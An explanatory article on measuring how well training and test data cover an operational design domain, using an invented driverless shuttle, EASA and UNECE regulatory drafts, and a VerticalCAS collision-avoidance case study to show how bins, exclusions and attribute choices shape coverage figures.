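# Measuring how well data and tests cover an operational design domain

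## What it means to cover an operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Engineers use the term mainly in automated driving, but now also in aviation and rail. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it as the operating conditions that a driving system is specifically designed for, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept for machine-readable domain descriptions, gives the examples of a motorway system that drives only on dry, four-lane divided motorways and a low-speed shuttle that follows fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists.

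An ODD describes the conditions in which a vehicle is intended to operate, but the vehicle may meet others. ASAM therefore uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle actually meets. A shuttle can leave its ODD while stationary, for example if snow falls and its ODD excludes snow.

Before people rely on such a system, its developers and assessors want to know whether the training data and tests include conditions from every part of the domain. They usually measure this by coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions that the data or tests contain.

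### A shuttle with ten attributes

To measure coverage, engineers first have to break the domain into parts. For example, a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would have manufacturers describe geographic limits, road type, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

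The running example is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers on fixed routes through one district of a town, at no more than 30 km/h. Its makers describe its domain with ten attributes of four values each. Where those values are ranges, a number on the boundary between two ranges belongs to the lower one.

| Attribute | Four values |
|---|---|
| Road type | one-lane street; two-lane street; bus lane; shared pedestrian area |
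| Junction ahead | none; T-junction; crossroads; roundabout |
| Road surface | dry; wet; snow-covered; icy |
| Rainfall | none; up to 2 mm/h; 2–10 mm/h; 10–30 mm/h |
| Visibility | 50–100 m; 100–200 m; 200–500 m; over 500 m |
| Light | daylight; dawn or dusk; night with street lamps; night without |
| Shuttle speed | 0–5 km/h; 5–10 km/h; 10–20 km/h; 20–30 km/h |
| Nearest road user | pedestrian; cyclist; car; lorry or bus |
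| Closing speed to that road user | up to 10 km/h; 10–25 km/h; 25–50 km/h; 50–80 km/h |
| Road users within 30 m | 1; 2–5; 6–15; more than 15 |

An attribute is one dimension of the domain, here one row of the table. Each of its four values is a bin, which may be a category (wet) or an interval (10–20 km/h). A cell combines one bin from every attribute. One example is "two-lane street, crossroads, wet, light rain, good visibility, dusk, 10–20 km/h, cyclist, closing at 10–25 km/h, two to five road users". Rain above 30 mm/h is not in the table, so it is outside the domain, and the shuttle should stop in such rain.

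The terms "situation" and "scenario" describe what happens inside a cell. A situation is a state of the surroundings from which events can unfold in several ways. For example, the shuttle nears the wet crossroads as a cyclist approaches from the right, and the cyclist may brake, swerve or ride straight across. A scenario describes one course of events, such as the cyclist riding across at 18 km/h when the shuttle is 12 metres away. A tester can vary both numbers. ASAM assigns behaviour to the scenario rather than the domain, so the domain includes the presence of cyclists but not what they do.

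### A fraction and its denominator

In its simplest form, coverage is the fraction of required cells that contain at least one data point. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use this definition for an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, and they require a coverage of 1. Lower values are hard to interpret.

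Counting the numerator is mostly bookkeeping, but the team has to choose the denominator, and that choice can change the result enormously. Suppose the shuttle team makes four test drives, each in a different bin of every attribute. Together the drives cover all forty bins in the table, so the team can truthfully report 100 percent coverage of bins. If the denominator is cells instead, of which the table allows just over a million, the same drives cover about 0.0004 percent.

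Less extreme choices also change the coverage figure. Engineers usually exclude combinations that cannot occur or that pose no danger, and Stefani and colleagues removed roughly 60 percent of their cells on such grounds. Excluding impossible combinations is sensible because nobody can test them, but exclusions can also raise the coverage figure. If a test set filled 30 percent of the original cells, and all of those cells were kept, its coverage would rise to 75 percent with no new tests. Narrower bins lower the figure because the same data must fill more cells. To interpret a coverage percentage, a reader therefore needs the attribute list, the bin limits and the list of exclusions. An assessor should probably look at the exclusions first.

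The denominator also excludes any attribute missing from the list. The shuttle's table has no row for roadworks, low sun or a dirty camera lens, so the team could fill every cell and still know nothing about any of them. ASAM accepts this as unavoidable. It cites the British domain taxonomy BSI PAS 1883, which states that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, and concludes that an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen reference.

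### Three questions behind one percentage

Even when people agree on the denominator, they use "coverage" to mean different things. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings, completeness and representativeness, in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if they follow the distribution of conditions that the domain description prescribes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both.

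An example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why the second property matters. A hypothetical classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Two testers each collect 1,000 pictures. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent; the other takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Both test sets are complete in the sense that they contain both animals, but neither result matches the accuracy a customer in Germany would experience. The ratio of dogs to cats there is about 3 to 4, which gives an accuracy of 90.7 percent.

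The testers could have calculated the right figure from their own pictures by weighting the two recognition rates by the true proportions. This corrects a test set with the wrong proportions if somebody knows the right ones, but it can't correct an incomplete test set, because one with no dogs gives no recognition rate for dogs.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict when the test budget is limited. If the shuttle meets snow in 1 percent of its operating time, 1,000 representative drives will include about ten in snow, and quite possibly none in snow at night with a cyclist nearby. A team that wants completeness will deliberately record a much larger share of drives in snow than the shuttle would normally make, and must then reweight its results before drawing conclusions about the average journey.

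Performance, meaning whether the system behaved correctly, is separate from both. A cell counts as covered once a test has been run in it, even if the shuttle hit the cyclist. A test can also cover a cell that contains a fault without revealing the fault. In their work on completeness, Stefani and colleagues explain this with a model from software engineering. For a test to reveal a fault, the program has to execute the faulty part, the execution has to corrupt the program's state, and the corrupted state has to reach an observable output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these. If a shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement, but would have driven past in the same way had it detected them, the tester sees no failure.

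### Training data and test data

Engineers apply the same coverage measures to training data and test data, although the two serve different purposes. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model does well on the training data, while engineers use test data to gather evidence about the finished system. EASA requires developers to set quality requirements for both, including completeness and representativeness, and Wiesbrock argues that the requirements for the two are the same.

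A gap in the training data has a different effect from a gap in the test data. If the training data contain no snow, the shuttle may never learn what a snow-covered kerb looks like. If snow is missing only from the test data, the shuttle may handle it well or badly, but the tests will not show which.

Developers often train on most of a pool of recordings and test on the rest, which makes it easy to have both gaps at once. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, point out that such a test cannot detect failures caused by unbalanced or insufficient training data, because the held-back part has the same defects. If the shuttle team recorded only from May to September, neither part contains snow, and the test score can still be excellent. They propose deriving the test set independently, from a description of the domain, and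 making it complete, representative and large enough for valid statistics. The test set must also stay independent, so once engineers use the failed snow drives for training, they need new snow drives for the next test.

### Why covering the code is not enough

Software engineers measured coverage long before ODDs existed. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and requirements coverage is the share of the written requirements that the tests check. Neither measures how well the tests cover the system's surroundings. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) explains what these measures can miss and proposes counting the situations a robot has met.

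In one example, a courier robot swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up and slides across snow-covered grass towards a crowd of children. Suppose its software has one branch for dry weather, one for wet and one for ice. Three test drives, one in each kind of weather, can execute every line, so code coverage reaches 100 percent even though the robot has never been tested on snow. The coverage report doesn't show the omission, because a branch that nobody wrote cannot be listed as unexecuted. Requirements coverage fails in the same way if nobody wrote a requirement about snow, because the robot then conforms to a faulty specification.

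Code coverage is even less informative for a learned system. The system's decision logic is in parameters set by training, as the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains, and not in branches written by a programmer. A basic neural network is a series of matrix multiplications with simple operations between them, and *TensorFuzz* (2018) notes that quite different inputs will often execute the same lines and branches. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs executed 100 percent of the code lines for each of fifteen networks, including three driving networks that took road images as input.

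Domain coverage starts from the surroundings instead. Snow has its own bin in the shuttle's table, so a test campaign without snow leaves visibly empty cells. This works only if whoever wrote the table thought of snow. Alexander and colleagues expect analysts to be less likely to repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions, because listing terrains, weathers and road users is a very indirect way of defining tests. This is plausible, though analysts and programmers from the same company and climate could still forget the same thing.

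### The uniformity hypothesis

Each cell contains an unlimited number of distinct situations, and testers try a handful of them at most. They treat that handful as representative by assuming that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout the cell. This assumption is called the uniformity hypothesis. Wiesbrock and Großmann illustrate it with a car's braking system whose testers divide speed into ranges of 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. Under the hypothesis, tests at 3.1 km/h and 4.9 km/h give the same result, so one of them is enough.

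*Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states the idea formally. The set of all possible tests is divided into subsets U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ that together cover it. The hypothesis is that if the system passes any one test in a subset Uᵢ, it passes every test in Uᵢ. If that is true, passing n tests, one from each subset, establishes that the system would pass them all. This reasoning is valid, so the only risk is that the hypothesis is false.

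Code coverage depends on the same kind of assumption. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), testers trust code coverage because they assume that inputs that exercise the same part of the code are homogeneous, meaning that either all of them trigger a failure or none does. Measures that use distance instead of cells assume that inputs close to a tested one behave as it did. Without some such assumption, a passed test would be evidence only about the input tested.

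The strict version is too strong for learned systems, since a neural network may recognise one cyclist and miss the next under what look like identical conditions. Wiesbrock therefore asks only that engineers keep subdividing until the failure rate is likely to be equal for all samples from the same class. A cell may then need many tests, which a simple covered-or-not count doesn't show. If the shuttle fails in a tenth of the moments in some cell, a single test there will pass nine times out of ten, and the team needs 22 independent tests for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Wiesbrock also concedes that hardly anyone has the capacity to subdivide this way systematically, and recommends a model as fine as is practical.

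In practice, the cells start as guesses. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, start with classes of inputs that experts believe to be equivalent. When a new test case contradicts that belief, engineers may have to split the class in two. For example, if the shuttle brakes at dusk for a cyclist with lamps but not for one without, and both rides fall in the same cell of the table, "cyclist" has to become two bins. The number of cells grows, and the reported coverage drops even though the team has lost no data.

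Alexander and colleagues look for ways to justify a class in advance, rather than wait for contradictions to show that it was too broad. Developers could draw on the conditions that have troubled similar systems in the past, on an abstract model of how a robot perceives and acts, or on a systematic refinement of the environment from general to specific. They could also deliberately seed faults in the system and see whether tests guided by the chosen cells expose them. Such experiments can show where a criterion is weak, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that experiments alone could ever justify it with the confidence that safety-critical systems need.

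## What regulators and standards ask to be shown

A team that wants approval for a system like the shuttle has to convince an authority that its data and tests cover the domain. In aviation, EASA has written detailed objectives for the data, while the rules for road vehicles centre on scenarios and an overall argument for safety. Neither these rules nor the main industry standards set a percentage of the domain that an applicant must cover.

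### EASA's objectives for data

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. The paper lists numbered objectives and, under most of them, "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept.

Under objective DA-03, the applicant first defines the parameters of the ODD (attributes, in the terms used here) and their ranges. EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the operational domain (ASAM uses this term differently). The component's ODD may have stricter weather limits than the system's operational domain, and it may need extra parameters, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. One parameter's range can also depend on another parameter. For example, the shuttle team might allow 30 km/h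 only when visibility exceeds 100 metres. Experts then check whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

Objective DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the training, validation and test sets against its own data quality requirements. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are the cells of the shuttle's table, and counting the data points in each. The applicant decides how finely to divide each parameter. EASA also suggests projecting the data onto two or three dimensions and looking for clusters and empty patches.

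To check that data are representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests of whether a parameter such as altitude or time of day follows the right distribution. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. It also wants applicants to decide how they will select and verify a technique before they use it, so that they don't pick a convenient one and justify it afterwards.

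EASA comes closest to requiring coverage in two later objectives. Under DM-08, the applicant reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test data cover all of it, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not define that level. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the evaluation of the trained model's performance covered "all pairs of ODD parameters". A matching objective requires the same confirmation for the model as installed on its final hardware.

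The shuttle's ten attributes form 45 pairs. Although other readings are possible, an engineer would naturally take "all pairs" to mean every combination of bins within each pair. That gives 16 combinations per pair and 720 in total. The four drives that covered every bin in the table would cover 180 of them, or 25 percent.

EASA in effect requires 100 percent coverage of both the pairs and the whole ODD, but the applicant chooses the bins. A shuttle team that used two bins per attribute instead of four would have only 180 combinations to cover and could meet the same objective with far fewer tests.

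### What MLEAP found

EASA had hoped for firmer criteria from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. *MLEAP*, the final summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, lists more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The team tried a selection of assessment methods, first on small public data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

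Several methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but the experiments on speech embeddings did not. No method could isolate even a few of the fifteen-odd factors. Galibert and colleagues conclude that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis, and that no single one is enough. Part of the trouble is that hardly anyone had built tools for this purpose, as the project noted in its presentation at an EASA conference (2024). The project advises specifying the data from the ODD first, then using the trained model's behaviour to find and correct what the specification missed.

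Werner (2025) notes in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that EASA specifies certain properties of an ODD but gives no guidance on its format or on how to produce one. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have proposed one method for counting filled cells and another for comparing data with expected operating conditions.

### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal keeps the scope of the 2024 concept paper, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes as AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The main change is in legal status, because EASA is turning guidance into detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance.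 It presents these as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

These are still draft rules. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. It extends the guidance to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The data objectives may be hard to apply to such a system because it generates much of its data during training, so a team cannot count the cells in that data beforehand.

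### Road vehicles: scenarios and a safety case

European law already covers vehicles like the shuttle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated parking. The Commission has since amended the regulation.

Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer documents the ODD, its acceptance criteria and the scenarios it selects, which are of three types. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable interactions inside the ODD, such as following a cyclist. Critical scenarios involve rare or difficult conditions, such as low sun glaring into a camera. Failure scenarios begin with a broken component.

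The manufacturer must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines this as an overall risk within the ODD that is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An overall figure gives little weight to rare conditions. If the shuttle operates in snow 1 percent of the time, it could be noticeably worse than a human driver in snow and still pass on average. This is one reason to require a documented selection of scenarios as well.

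The newer United Nations rules go further. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two closely related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States and China, write such texts into their national rules.

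Both texts rely on a safety case, which must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the draft global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

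Scenarios connect the ODD to the safety case. The drafting papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* include an annex on identifying behavioural competencies and scenarios from the ODD. A behavioural competency is something the vehicle must be able to do. For example, the shuttle's domain contains cyclists and crossroads, so the shuttle must be able to give way to a cyclist at a crossroads. The team would then need scenarios that test this at various speeds and distances.

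During the drafting of the guidance, WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering group, proposed correcting a sentence about safety cases on the ground that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour (*ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A manufacturer that relies on its ODD table to show that a new route adds nothing new would therefore have to consider separately whether people there drive or cycle differently.

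### When the assessor finds a gap

A manufacturer chooses most of its own scenarios, and two draft explanations from April 2026 address what an assessor could do about the ones it left out. SAE proposed that an assessor may identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request additional tests of them, under protocols that both sides agree on. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would also let the assessor vary a scenario's starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. These variations would have to be reasonable and possible with the test tools.

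The other draft, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), concerns confirmatory tests, which the assessor uses to check the manufacturer's claims. It would have assessors take account of the ODD, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing these tests, and would allow simulation. Both drafts also cover behaviour at the edge of the ODD and outside it. An assessor of the shuttle could therefore ask for a missing test with a cyclist on snow at night. The assessor could also raise the rainfall in an existing scenario from 28 to 32 mm/h to check whether the shuttle detects that it has left its ODD and stops.

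Such explanations are meant for a guidance and interpretation document that is still a draft. It covers how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and carry out confirmatory tests. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles reviewed the draft in September 2026 and sent it to the World Forum, which may adopt it in March 2027, according to the record of UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

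Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect before that. Shortly after the June vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in roughly a month. The treaty notice of 30 July 2026 sets a later date and still lists the text as a draft regulation (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, which would be about 30 January 2027. The first assessors may therefore have to judge safety cases for some weeks without agreed guidance.

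They may also find gaps in the regulation. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The drafting group plans further work on the testing provisions in a second phase.

### What the industry standards add

Four standards cover parts of the method. ISO 34505, published in June 2025, covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them, according to its listing in BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against the sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, so developers must look for hazardous scenarios missing from their own list. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety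 engineering to AI in road vehicles, including the data sets used to train and test it. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, but not how well the product must perform.

### Should there be a number?

Without a required percentage, the applicant must explain why its chosen attributes and ranges describe the domain, why the bins are fine enough, and why the combinations it left out cannot occur or do not matter. It must also justify its methods and its selection of scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. EASA asks for one figure, a bound on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. But it concedes that for large neural networks, current theory often gives bounds too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

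The best argument for leaving the percentage open is that a fixed one would be easy to game. If a regulator required tests to cover 90 percent of cells, a team could pass by using larger cells, even though the uniformity hypothesis is less likely to hold in them. With four bins per attribute, the shuttle's table has about a million cells, and 10,000 test drives that each stayed in one cell could fill at most 1 percent of them. With two bins per attribute, there are 1,024 cells, and the same drives might fill nearly all of them. A single figure would also treat every component the same, whereas EASA expects stricter data requirements for components that need a higher level of assurance. MLEAP's findings also suggest that no measure is yet good enough to base a threshold on.

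An open standard, however, leaves a lot to the individual assessor. Two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and under the 1958 treaty an approval from the more lenient one generally counts in the other's country too. Applicants also have a commercial interest in finding that the data they already own are sufficient. EASA's advice to choose methods in advance helps, but only if the assessor can see when the choice was made. Expert judgement is also expensive, and a small authority may lack the staff to challenge a large manufacturer.

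The regulators are probably right not to set a coverage percentage, but they could standardise how applicants report one. They could require every applicant to submit its attribute list, bin limits and exclusions, with the coverage figure before and after the exclusions, so that assessors could at least compare applications. If the final guidance gives assessors the right to ask for missing scenarios, that would be a useful further check, because a manufacturer that cannot predict which combination the assessor will pick has less to gain from making its bins too wide.

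## Dividing the domain into cells that can be counted

Regulators leave the bins and exclusions to the applicant, so an assessor has to judge how the applicant chose them. In their completeness study, Stefani and colleagues propose that engineers start from the list of attributes, group related ones, and work out how the rest depend on one another. The engineers then remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter, choose the bins, count the cells and list the empty ones. They group early because grouping changes which attributes exist, and choose bins late to avoid subdividing parts of the domain they are about to drop.

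### Listing the attributes

Every attribute multiplies the number of cells by its number of values. The shuttle has ten attributes with four values each, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. At one minute per test, testing each cell once would take about two years of continuous testing. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for low sun, which the table lacks, would double the count and the time. Much smaller grids are also a problem. *SCALOFT* (Proma et al., 2025) describes the surroundings of a drone in an underground mine by airflow, dust, methane, light, wall material and other conditions. These have thousands of combinations, and the paper reports that simulating every one is often infeasible.

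So teams have a reason to keep the list of attributes short. If the list is too short, there will be failures nobody can explain, for instance when mud on the camera lens hides one cyclist and not the next. An unnecessary attribute is harder to spot. If the results never change with the type of junction, the team might drop that attribute, but only after varying it together with the others, because junction type could matter only at night.

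The team also has to decide whether the attributes describe the world or the model's inputs. For aircraft collision avoidance, the researchers at the German Aerospace Center use the few numbers the network receives as attributes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that other descriptions of the same kind of system include weather and the pilot's reaction time. The shuttle team must describe the world, because its inputs are camera images and a grid over pixel values would be meaningless.

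Wiesbrock argues that a complex ODD needs a more general description than a table or tree of attributes, one that records the things in the domain, their properties and the logical relations between them. The shuttle's table, for example, describes the nearest road user and only counts the others, so it cannot record that a cyclist is hidden behind a lorry.

### Grouping related attributes

Grouping merges attributes that describe similar conditions. Stefani and colleagues give the example of combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one attribute. The shuttle team could merge rainfall and road surface, which have 16 combinations, into one attribute with five values: dry, wet without rain, wet with up to 10 mm/h, wet with more than 10 mm/h, and snow or ice. The grid would shrink to 5 × 4⁸ = 327,680 cells, less than a third of the original.

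However, the new attribute no longer separates snow from ice. If the shuttle can stop on packed snow but slides on ice, one successful test on snow makes the whole cell count as covered and hides a serious fault. Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting a group again, or running a sensitivity analysis, to see whether any new dangerous behaviour appears. Their own case study has only five attributes and did not need grouping, so they have not yet shown how well this step works on a large domain.

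### Dependencies and impossible combinations

Physics rules out some combinations of attribute values. If the shuttle is travelling at 5 km/h or less, a pedestrian would have to run faster than any sprinter on record to close on it at more than 50 km/h. The team can safely remove that combination, which contains 4⁷ = 16,384 cells. At higher shuttle speeds, a pedestrian can close that fast, for example by running at 21 km/h towards a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h. A rule that excluded pedestrian closing speeds above 50 km/h at every shuttle speed would remove four times as many cells, including some that can occur.

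Other dependencies are only statistical. Heavy rain usually reduces visibility, but visibility sometimes stays above 500 metres. Engineers can estimate such relationships from data, taking care not to mistake correlation for cause. However, Stefani and colleagues point out that a joint probability distribution doesn't remove any cells if the goal is to cover every combination, however unlikely. It can help the team decide which empty cells to fill first. The team could also drop very improbable cells if the certification authority accepts this.

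Claims that a cell is impossible are easy to check against data, because any data point in that cell means that either the rule excluding it or a sensor is wrong. For instance, the shuttle team might exclude dry roads in heavy rain, then find a recording of the shuttle driving out of an underpass in a downpour.

This check doesn't work for cells that the team excludes as harmless, because data can legitimately fall in them. For these cells, the team has to show that nothing the system might do there would lead to harm, which is a much stronger claim.

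### Choosing bin widths

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 require well-defined coverage but leave the bin limits to domain-specific standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement. The usual argument for narrow bins is that the uniformity hypothesis is more likely to hold in them. The shuttle's highest speed bin, 20–30 km/h, is probably too wide. If the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h and nearly 12 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. With a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, it stops in time from 21 km/h and hits them from 29 km/h, but a test at either speed is enough to count the cell as covered.

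A boundary at 25 km/h would separate these two outcomes and raise the number of cells by a quarter, to 1,310,720. Visibility, shuttle speed and closing speed consist entirely of intervals, so every one of their bins can be split in two. Doing so would multiply the grid by 2³ = 8, to 8,388,608 cells. If the team could split every bin of all ten attributes, the factor would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the grid would have more than a billion cells.

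Coarse bins are therefore tempting, and they also improve the reported figure. Consider only shuttle speed and closing speed, which form 16 cells, and suppose the team has made four test drives:

| Shuttle speed | Closing speed | Cell with four bins each | Cell with two bins each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 8 km/h | 0–5, up to 10 | 0–10, up to 25 |
| 9 km/h | 30 km/h | 5–10, 25–50 | 0–10, 25–80 |
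| 15 km/h | 20 km/h | 10–20, 10–25 | 10–30, up to 25 |
| 28 km/h | 60 km/h | 20–30, 50–80 | 10–30, 25–80 |

With four bins per attribute, the drives fill 4 of 16 cells, or 25 percent. If the team merges neighbouring bins, the same drives fill 4 of 4 cells, and the team can report 100 percent coverage without any new test. Among other gaps, the merged grid hides that nobody has tested the shuttle above 20 km/h while it slowly catches up with a cyclist.

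Bins can also be too narrow for the data. In their work on representativeness, Stefani and colleagues used 100 bins for most variables but only 20 for an aircraft speed that varied over a small range, because 100 would have left many bins almost empty. They set the number of bins through a separate analysis and do not allow anyone to change it later to reach full coverage. This rule seems sensible for any applicant, since it removes the temptation in the example above.

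### Counting cells and listing the empty ones

Once the grid is fixed, a script calculates the coverage and, more usefully, lists the empty cells. Engineers convert these cells back into physical values, run new scenarios with them and count again, until no required cell is empty. With a million cells, the shuttle team would probably have to settle for an easier target, such as covering all pairs or triples of values.

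The pattern of empty cells can also reveal mistakes in earlier steps. If nearly all of them involve snow, the team has a gap in its data. If they are scattered evenly over the grid, the bins may be too fine for any realistic test campaign to fill. If a few cells stay empty despite repeated attempts to fill them, the team may have missed a physical constraint that rules them out.

### VerticalCAS: from 55 million cells to 76,416

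Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, called the intruder, gets too close. Julian and Kochenderfer published this open-source research system, inspired by an early version of a real collision avoidance system, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Once a second, it issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

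The domain has five attributes. Stefani and colleagues divided relative altitude, from −1,500 to +1,500 feet, into 100 bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. The vertical rates of the pilot's own aircraft and of the intruder each run from −3,200 to +3,200 feet per minute and have 32 bins each. The time until the aircraft are closest has 60 bins of one second, and the previous advisory has nine values. Multiplying the five counts gives 55,296,000 cells.

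| Step | Cells left |
|---|---|
| Full grid: 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 |
| Merge the nine previous advisories into one bin | 6,144,000 |
| Merge the intruder's 32 vertical rates into one bin | 192,000 |
| Apply the altitude bound | 152,832 |
| Remove aircraft that are moving apart vertically | 76,416 |

They merged the previous advisories because that variable keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are. They merged the intruder's vertical rates because the intruder flew level in all their simulations.

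The altitude bound comes from asking how large a vertical gap can still turn into a collision in the time left. If the intruder flies level, only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close at most 53.3 × τ feet. A near collision requires only that the gap shrink to 100 feet, so the largest gap that still matters is

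h_max(τ) = 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ,

up to the limit of 1,500 feet set by the domain. With 10 seconds left, any gap above 633 feet is safe. The bound reaches the full 1,500 feet when τ = (1,500 − 100) / 53.3 ≈ 26 seconds, and before that point in the encounter no altitude can be excluded.

The last step removes cells in which the aircraft are already moving apart, for example because the pilot is below the intruder and descending. This leaves half of the vertical-rate bins (16 of 32) at every altitude, so the altitude bound must have left twice the final count, or 152,832 cells. The last step therefore removed about twice as many cells as the altitude bound did.

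Stefani and colleagues then counted how many cells their existing simulation data filled. The 1.97 million rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent. After the two physical constraints removed some cells, the data filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62 percent. These exclusions lowered the coverage figure, though exclusions usually raise it, because a larger share of the removed cells than of the remaining ones had been filled. Nearly 70 percent of the filled cells were among those removed.

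The simulations were not designed for coverage, so these low figures are less surprising than they look. They do show how little we can learn from checking one attribute at a time. Stefani and colleagues' work on representativeness, which also uses 1.97 million rows but slightly different ranges, found data in about 90 percent of the altitude bins, 64 percent of the vertical-rate bins and all of the time bins.

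The remaining 74,415 cells may be hard to fill. In these simulations, the pilot's aircraft began to avoid the intruder about 30 seconds before the closest point, so if the system works well, the two aircraft will rarely be 50 feet apart and still converging two seconds before that point. To test such a cell, engineers would have to start the simulation in that state.

Equal bins may also be a poor fit. Stefani and colleagues used them for simplicity, but say that bins should be narrower where small differences affect safety more. Julian and Kochenderfer used bins of varying width to analyze VerticalCAS, dividing altitude into 380 segments that were narrowest where the aircraft are close together. They also used a tool that finds every advisory the network could give within a cell, so they did not have to assume that one test represents the whole cell. This kind of analysis is possible for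 very small networks with a few numerical inputs, but not for a shuttle's camera system.

### Did the reduction lose anything that matters?

Stefani and colleagues state that the 60 percent reduction preserved all safety-relevant combinations. That reduction came only from the physical constraints, which account for about 0.2 percent of all the cells removed. They removed the rest by merging the previous advisories and the intruder's vertical rates.

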